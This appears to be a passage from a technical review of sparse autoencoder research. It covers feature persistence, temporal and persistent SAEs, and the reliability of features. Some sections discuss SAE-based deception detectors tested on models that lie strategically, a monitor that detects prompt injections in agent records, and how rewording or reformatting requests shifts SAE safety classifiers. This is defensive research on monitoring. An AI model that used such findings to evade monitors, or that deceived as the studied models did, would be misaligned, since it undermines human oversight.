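The comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs in one respect. The cue-only passages had to include words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-free passages had to leave such words out. Wang and colleagues call this a stress test anchored to the baselines. Nobody designed passages around the weaknesses of Mean-Chunk features, so the test may not include whatever misleads those features.

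Scoring could also favour longer units. A token-level feature can exceed the cutoff at any token, so keeping false alarms on the Pile below 5% can require a high cutoff. To check this, the team averaged the token-level activations over 128-token stretches and set new cutoffs. For backtracking, BatchTopK's cue-only rejection rose by 24 percentage points, but its recall on the original passages fell by 31 points. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points, so scoring does not explain its poor cue-free recall.

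All the passages, including the originals, are model-written. Automatic checks and a blind review removed failed rewrites, but a feature could still respond to DeepSeek V4 Pro's characteristic way of telling a story about a changed plan. Human-written passages would test this. The 5% cutoff is also too lenient for searching ordinary text. If backtracking occurred in 1 in 1,000 documents, the Mean-Chunk feature's precision could be as low as 1.3%.

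### Changing the presentation of a request

To use paired passages, researchers must decide what the concept is and which words signal it. They can avoid both decisions by leaving a request alone and changing the text around it. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs on eight language models. Some changes added an irrelevant sentence or wrapped the request in a new format, and others were small edits to punctuation or individual words. The researchers always measured activations at the same point in the original request.

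To find recurring changes, the researchers looked for features whose activation moved in the same direction in at least four of five observations, then kept those that moved most. On new variants, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same candidate pool.

In all 27 SAEs, added context and format wrappers changed the selected features more than small edits did. The difference averaged 87% of an SAE's mean response over all six types of change. It appeared for all 1,000 prompts when the researchers combined the SAEs' results.

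Not every change of this kind is an error. A hidden state also carries information about earlier text, so a feature for the subject of an irrelevant sentence may correctly become active. The study doesn't compare the features with labels, so it can't distinguish these correct responses from misses and false alarms.

The changes affect detectors built on SAE features. The researchers trained two linear safety classifiers, one on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B, and froze them before altering the prompts. Features that changed repeatedly shifted the classifier's score about 11 times as much on Gemma and 17 times as much on Llama as other features with similar classifier weights. Twenty of the repeatedly changing features per prompt accounted for 43% of the total shift on Gemma and 56% on Llama, counting increases and decreases alike. A safety classifier tested only on plainly worded requests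 could therefore behave differently when the same requests appear in a longer document or an unfamiliar format.

### Features labelled "deception"

A feature labelled "deception" may respond to passages about lying but not when the model itself lies. When the goal is to catch a dishonest model, a lie the model tells without using any words connected with deception is a cue-free case, and a novel about a fraudster that uses many such words is a cue-only case.

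*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features labelled as related to deception in a game where models lied strategically. The features failed to detect the lying, and adjusting them failed to prevent it. The paper suggests that the automated labels may describe the features poorly, or that strategic deception may involve many features at once. The researchers call these observations preliminary.

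They had more success with insider trading scenarios, where they ignored labels and looked for the features whose activations differed most between responses. Some of these features separated the responses clearly. But like the reasoning candidates, features chosen this way may be responding to wording that happens to differ between the two groups.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) offers the clearest positive result. The researchers told a model to answer truthfully or deceptively and picked the two features at each layer that differed most between the conditions. At layer 16, one was active almost exclusively under truthful instructions. At layer 32, the pattern reversed, with strong activation under deceptive instructions. The same doubt applies here, because a feature that merely registered an instruction to deceive could produce this result without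 tracking whether the answer was false. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the features on lies that nobody requested and on truthful answers given despite an instruction to lie.

Combining many features doesn't clearly help either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception classifiers trained on SAE features from Gemma 2 27B with classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, both about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE versions did slightly worse or about the same on most datasets. The main exception was a set of scenarios involving pressure to cause harm, where SAE features improved some classifiers, perhaps by separating deception from related safety signals.

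## Measuring how long a feature persists

A feature that detects backtracking in a reworded passage may fire on only one of the passage's tokens. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed ways to measure how long a feature stays active, and trained SAEs whose features stay active longer.

### Why features flicker

A standard SAE encodes each token separately. Halfway through a paragraph about photosynthesis, the hidden states carry information about plant biology, but also about the current word, its grammar and the words likely to follow. A feature's score therefore rises and falls from token to token even while the subject stays the same.

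After training, a BatchTopK SAE sets any score below a fixed cutoff to zero, which turns these fluctuations into gaps in the feature's firing. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and a plant-biology feature scores 3.1, 0.9, 1.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 2.2 on six successive tokens. The feature fires only on the first, third and sixth tokens, even though its score before the cutoff never fell below 0.7.

The sparsity limit makes flickering more likely. If only 20 features can be active on each token, a feature that stayed active through a 200-token passage would take up one of those 20 places on every token. Training favours the features that most reduce the reconstruction error on each token, and these often describe the word itself. The loss does not reward the SAE for using the same feature on the next token.

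Bhalla and colleagues show the effect on a text that joins part of Newton's *Principia* in Latin, an exam question about genetics, and an English translation of the *Bhagavad Gita*. The most active features of a Matryoshka SAE had labels such as "sentence endings or periods". These features fluctuated on almost every token and were active in all three passages, so they did little to show where one passage ended and the next began.

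### Temporal SAEs and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues train on pairs of adjacent tokens to reduce flickering. Their Temporal SAE sets aside 20% of its features as a high-level group, and an extra loss term encourages that group to activate similarly on both tokens. The remaining features learn to reconstruct whatever the high-level group leaves out.

Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between the group's activations on the second token of pair *i* and its activations on the first token of pair *j*, so that *s*ᵢᵢ compares two neighbours. In a batch of *N* pairs, half of the extra term is

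$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\ln\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{ii}\Big)$$

The other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. The loss is contrastive because it is low when a token's activations resemble its own neighbour's more than those of tokens from other pairs.

Comparing each pair against other pairs stops the SAE from achieving consistency by keeping the same features active all the time. With two pairs in a batch, a similarity of 0.8 to the right neighbour and 0.2 to the wrong one gives a loss of 0.44. If the activations were identical on every token of every text, all the similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to ln 2, or 0.69. When Bhalla and colleagues instead used a plain penalty on differences between neighbours, the high-level features became less smooth. Classifiers limited to five features became 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying a question's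 subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

Their smoothness score measures how sharply activations change between adjacent tokens. For a sequence on which *n*′ features fire at least once, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\max_t\frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)-f_i(\mathbf{x}_{t-1})|}{\|\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{x}_{t-1}\|}$$

Lower scores mean smoother activations. The denominator allows a feature to change more when the hidden state changes a lot. On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE. But over all its features, the Temporal SAE scored 0.13, the same as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

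The score is a poor measure of duration because it uses only each feature's largest jump. If the hidden state changes by 20 at every step, a feature that stays on, with activations of 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, scores 4/20 = 0.2. A feature that flickers, with activations of 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and 0, gets the same score because its largest jump is also 4. Halving a feature's activations also halves its score, even if it fires on the same tokens.

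A second team, Luo and colleagues, trained Temporal SAEs on the same layers of the same two models and got a different result on one of the models.

| Smoothness of Temporal SAE features | High-level group | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

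On Pythia-160M, the order of the two groups is reversed. Differences in training or a swapped pair of columns could explain this. Until the cause is known, the evidence that the contrastive loss produces smoother features is stronger for Gemma than for Pythia.

In another spliced text, Bhalla and colleagues saw the Temporal SAE's most active features switch on and off near the boundaries between passages, but some kept firing in later passages on unrelated subjects. The researchers suggest that these features may reveal earlier context that the language model retains. Even if so, those firings would be false alarms for anyone using such a feature to find text about its subject.

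A feature that responds consistently across neighbouring tokens can still respond inconsistently to different wordings of the same content. For example, the Temporal SAE's backtracking feature missed nearly all the passages without cue words.

### Persistence in the hidden state

Luo and colleagues measure how long a feature's signal remains in the hidden state, whether or not the feature keeps firing. They start with the projection *p*ₜ = **d**ⱼ·**x**ₜ, which is how far the hidden state extends along feature *j*'s decoder direction. The feature's empirical persistence after τ tokens is

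$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau}\mid f_j \text{ fires at } t]-\mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid f_j \text{ fires at } t]-\mathbb{E}[p_t]}$$

where 𝔼 marks an average. Suppose the projection averages 2 over all tokens and 10 on tokens where the feature fires. If it averages 4 on tokens that come 16 places after a firing, then *R*(16) = (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.25, so a quarter of the original rise remains. A value of 0 means that the projection has returned to its usual level.

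The team computed *R* for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on both models, at distances from 1 to 512 tokens. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. Each sentence in the control still makes sense, but the topic doesn't carry over from one to the next.

In natural documents, persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, while in the control it fell to roughly zero much sooner. Fitting a curve of the form τ^(−β) to each decline gave a β of about 0.32 for natural documents and about 0.9 for the control. On those curves, persistence after 64 tokens is 26% of its value after one token in natural documents, but only about 2% in the control. The long-lasting part of the signal therefore depends on the document's continuity, not just on links between words within a sentence.

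A high *R* doesn't show that a feature keeps firing. In the earlier six-token example, the score stayed positive throughout while the feature was inactive on half of the tokens. A high *R* also doesn't show that the signal comes from that feature alone, because decoder directions overlap and another feature for the same subject can raise the projection.

*R* also needs no labels, so it is easy to compute for thousands of features, but it can't show whether the signal ended at the right time. A feature that stays raised for 100 tokens after a subject ends could have a higher *R* than one that stops on time. To check the timing, a researcher would need texts with marked subject boundaries, and could then count the tokens on each side where the feature is raised.

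If the hidden state keeps a feature's signal, earlier activations should help an SAE reconstruct later tokens. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding a weighted copy of each feature's earlier activation to a standard SAE's reconstruction. The largest improvement came from activations one token earlier, which reduced the reconstruction error by only 0.89%. Earlier activations from the shuffled text did not reduce the error.

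### Persistent SAEs

These results led Luo and colleagues to design an SAE in which every feature has a memory of its own. In a Persistent SAE, the encoder still produces a sparse activation *a*ⱼ on each token. The feature also has a state *h*ⱼ, which combines the new activation with the previous state:

$$h_{j,t}=\lambda_j\,h_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

The decoder reconstructs the hidden state from these states instead of from the activations. Each feature has its own coefficient λⱼ, which is learned in training and lies between 0 and 0.999. If carrying a feature forward helps reconstruct the hidden state at later tokens, its λⱼ tends to rise. With Temporal SAEs, by contrast, researchers must choose in advance how many features belong to the high-level group.

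When a feature stops receiving new activations, its state shrinks by a factor of λ at each token. The half-life, the number of tokens it takes to fall by half, is therefore

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}$$

| λ | Half-life in tokens | Left after 20 tokens | Left after 350 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 12% | under 0.001% |
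| 0.99 | 69 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 98% | 70% |

The first two rows correspond to the median and 95th percentile on Pythia-160M, so almost all of that SAE's features lose more than half of their state within one token. Features tended to persist longer in larger models, but the median on Pythia-12B was still only 0.34.

Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ "slow" and the 50% with the lowest λ "fast". Even slow features can have short half-lives. The slowest of the paper's five examples for Gemma 2 2B is a cosmology feature with a λ of 0.918 and a half-life of about eight tokens. The five slow examples from Pythia-160M have half-lives between 0.7 and 2 tokens.

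A longer memory can fill gaps between firings, but it also makes the state slower to change when a passage starts or ends. Suppose a feature with a λ of 0.9 has an activation of 10 on every token of a passage about its subject and 0 elsewhere. Its state takes seven tokens to rise above 5 at the start of the passage, and 22 tokens to fall below 1 after the end. With a threshold of 5, the state would be too low on the first six tokens of the passage and still above the threshold on the first six tokens after it. A lower threshold would reduce the misses at the start but add false alarms after the end.

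Zero is a poor threshold for the state because a feature that has fired once keeps a small positive value long afterwards. On Gemma 2 2B, about 560 features had a non-zero state on an average token, while only about 23 had a non-zero new activation. Most of the extra values are small and contribute little to the reconstruction.

The slow features' state changes smoothly partly because the update rule smooths it. On Gemma, the state had a smoothness score of 0.034 (lower is smoother), but the activations that feed into it scored 0.263, worse than those of any ordinary SAE in the comparison. The encoder had learned intermittent activations whose average changes slowly, rather than activations that stay on.

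### Slow features are harder to explain

Slow features had lower average automated interpretability scores than fast features, at 0.79 versus 0.89 on Gemma and 0.84 versus 0.93 on Pythia-160M. Fast features are often easy to describe and predict because they respond to a particular string, such as the phrase "all of" or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. The slow features in the paper's examples have broader labels, such as "mathematical concepts and terms related to Banach spaces and polynomials".

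The test may put slow features at a disadvantage, because the judge has to predict token-by-token activations rather than the state. Luo and colleagues also found that slower features fire relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. If a feature for cosmology fires on some of the commas in a passage about cosmology, the label "cosmology" describes the passage well but doesn't help the judge predict which commas. Luo and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between persistent features and a token-level test.

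The lower scores are still a practical problem. Choosing features by their interpretability scores tends to select ones that persist only briefly, and the more persistent features have less reliable labels.

### Tracking a subject

To test what the slow features retain, Luo and colleagues joined exam passages from five subjects so that the subject changed at known points. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the subject at each token. The figures below, for Gemma 2 2B, are the classifier's AUROC (0.5 is chance) and the share of the hidden states' variance that each SAE reconstructs.

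| Representation | 1% of features | All features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random features | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| BatchTopK with a moving average, random features | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 0.56 | 0.83 | 73% |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The slowest 1% of features (164) did almost as well as the whole Persistent SAE. Their selection used no subject labels, so λ appears to be a good guide to which features carry information about the subject.

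The moving average in the second row uses a λ of 0.9 for every feature of the BatchTopK SAE, which was trained without memory. With all features available, it identified subjects better than the Persistent SAE, but its reconstruction was much worse because it also blurs the features for individual words. Averaging an ordinary SAE's output may therefore be enough for a researcher who only wants to know the current subject. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the information in a few features without giving up reconstruction quality.

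These classifiers combine many features, so the results don't show that any single slow feature covers a subject. Another experiment suggests that groups of features cover a subject together. For each feature, the team found the eight others that most often fired near it, then compared activations after a switch to a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The feature was more active when the subject continued, but the difference was larger for those eight, and lasted for up to 256 tokens.

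### Detecting an earlier prompt injection

Persistence matters most when a monitor has to retain information from much earlier in the text. For example, an AI agent may read a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions an attacker has planted in an email or web page, and act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B as a monitor to read records of such tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for testing agents.

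The experiment included only failed attacks, because a successful attack usually leaves an obvious sign, such as a transfer of money. For each representation, a classifier was trained at the last token of the untrusted text to distinguish injected from harmless text, then applied without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later.

Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at the end of the untrusted text. Their accuracy fell towards chance later in the context, while slow features kept a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's hidden state along a direction built from slow features also had the largest effect on the monitor's answer to whether the record contained an injection.

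Luo and colleagues suggest that the slow features retain the signal partly through their decaying state and partly by firing again later. The half-lives mainly support the second explanation. With the cosmology feature's λ of 0.918, less than a trillionth of the original state would remain after 350 tokens. A feature would need a λ of about 0.998 to keep even half. Unless a few features have values that high, the hidden state must still carry information about the injection, and the slow features must keep responding to it.

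The injection test lacks the moving-average comparison that did so well at identifying subjects, so part of the advantage may come from averaging over several tokens. The test also includes only two types of attack, so the classifier may have learned their typical wording and might not detect an injection written in another way. Because each classifier uses a group of features, the test doesn't measure the precision or sensitivity of an individual feature.

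### Encoding whole passages

Another way to avoid flickering is to encode whole passages instead of individual tokens. Wang and colleagues built passage-level SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, by dividing text into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaging the hidden states within each chunk. Each SAE has 65,536 features and activates an average of 128 of them per chunk.

The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average. The average still contains information about particular words and formatting, so the Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the neighbouring chunk's average instead. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so neither average contains information about the other chunk except through what the chunks have in common. The Joint-Chunk SAE does both tasks, using all its features to reconstruct its own chunk's average and half of them to predict the neighbour's.

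To measure persistence between chunks, Wang and colleagues define persistence lift. For each feature, they take the share of neighbouring pairs in which it fires in both chunks and subtract the same share for pairs from different documents:

$$\Delta_f = P(\text{fires in both}\mid\text{same document}) - P(\text{fires in both}\mid\text{shuffled})$$

The shuffled pairs have the same lengths as the real ones. Subtracting the shuffled pairs' share removes coincidences, so a feature that fires on everything has a lift of zero. The team averaged the lift over features that fired often enough in 2,048 pairs, and Cross-Chunk had the highest average of the designs.

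The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of frequency entirely. Suppose a feature fires in a share *p* of chunks. It can't fire in both chunks of a pair more often than it fires in one, so the first term is at most *p*. In shuffled pairs, its firings are independent and the second term is about *p*². Therefore

$$\Delta_f \le p-p^2$$

The maximum is 0.25 for a feature that fires in half of all chunks and 0.0099 for one that fires in 1% of them.

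| Firing rate | Chance of firing again in the neighbouring chunk | Lift | Lift ÷ (*p* − *p*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.0200 | 0.125 |

The second of these invented features has twice the lift, although it usually stops firing after one chunk. An average over the dictionary therefore depends heavily on the features that fire more often. Dividing the lift by *p* − *p*², as in the last column, gives the correlation between firing in one chunk and firing in the next, which is easier to compare across features.

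Comparing passage-level SAEs with token-level ones is even harder, because a token-level feature counts as firing in a chunk if it is active on any of the chunk's tokens. A feature that fires at random on 5% of tokens is active in 99.9% of 128-token chunks, so its lift can't exceed about 0.0014.

Cross-Chunk's lead is also unsurprising, because its training rewards information that helps predict the neighbouring chunk, and features that fire in both chunks are a natural way to carry that information. It may include the document's language, format or style as well as its subject, and lift can't distinguish between these because it uses no labels.

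Wang and colleagues say that Cross-Chunk features are selective as well as persistent. They base this partly on plots of the five most active features of each SAE over four passages, about programming, medicine, news and mathematics. In the news passage, most of Cross-Chunk's activity was in features with relevant labels, while some of the active token-level features had labels from other fields. The plots are useful illustrations, but four passages are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

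A retrieval test gives broader evidence that the SAE's features as a whole carry content from one passage to another. The task was to match a chunk with another from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared little vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. The test compares whole sets of activations, so it doesn't measure the sensitivity of any one feature.

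### Encoding whole turns in a conversation

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) applies averaging to conversations with an AI assistant. Its SAE uses a fixed number of features to reconstruct the average activation over one turn, either the user's or the assistant's. With a standard SAE, the number of feature activations a researcher has to examine grows with the length of the text. At 20 features per token, a 500-token turn has 10,000 activations.

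According to a language-model judge, turn-averaged features described the main characteristics of a turn more completely than token-level features did. This doesn't show that they are more selective, because a description can cover everything important in a turn and still include irrelevant features.

A turn is a more natural unit than a chunk of fixed length, because it usually has one speaker and one purpose. But turns vary in length, and averaging over a long turn weakens any brief signal. If a hidden state has a component of 10 along some direction for 10 tokens of a 500-token turn, and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.2. So a single harmful sentence in a long answer might not activate the corresponding feature. The longer chunks in a Mean-Chunk SAE have the same problem.

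Averaging also prevents researchers from measuring how long a feature persists within the averaged unit. A turn-averaged feature has one activation for the whole turn, so researchers can't tell from it whether the relevant content lasted for a sentence or the entire turn. For that detail, they still need token-level features or shorter units of text.

### Persistence across dictionaries

A feature that stays active throughout a subject may still be missing from the next SAE someone trains. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, about 42% of the features in a Pythia-160M SAE recurred, though Gerasimov and colleagues found a higher rate on GPT-2. If one team publishes selectivity scores for randomly chosen features from the Pythia SAE, a second team that retrains it with a new seed can expect to find counterparts for fewer than half of them.

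Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examine what happens when the dictionary grows. They suppose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. Under certain assumptions, including a suitable sparsity level, they prove that an SAE with *m* features recovers every basic feature whose frequency *p*ᵢ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_{(j)}$$

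where *p*₍ⱼ₎ is the frequency of the *j*-th most common basic feature and *C* is a constant. The sum covers everything too rare to be among the top *m*. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more features meet the condition, while those that already met it remain.

The team tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of decoder directions on one model and 69.4% on the other had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in every larger SAE. When the team instead matched features by the correlation between their activations, the shares with a match in every larger SAE were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist.

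Training data made a larger difference. When trained on different selections of text, pairs of SAEs with 16,384 features each shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older way to find the main directions in data, the overlap was mostly about 1%. These results may not apply to SAEs trained on individual tokens, where much of the hidden state concerns the current word.

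Two features with matching decoder directions can still fire on different inputs. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, and even features with closer directions can have different encoders. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the best feature for words beginning with "a" had almost the same main component in two SAEs, with a weight of 0.91 in one and 0.92 in the other. Decoder matching would probably pair the two features, but their sensitivity differed greatly.

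| Dictionary width | Sensitivity to "ab" | Sensitivity to "ap" | Sensitivity to "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The larger SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which responded to most of these cases in place of the general feature, an effect called absorption. A sensitivity measured in the smaller SAE would therefore be badly wrong for the apparent counterpart in the larger one. In still larger SAEs, the general feature recovered. The drop also disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per text as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit had caused it.

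A feature with a similar direction in another SAE is only a candidate, and the researcher still has to measure precision and sensitivity again. Comparing activations is a better way to match features than comparing directions, provided the text contains enough examples of the concept. If the concept is rare, two features can have matching activations on almost every token because neither fires, so the comparison should focus on tokens where at least one does.
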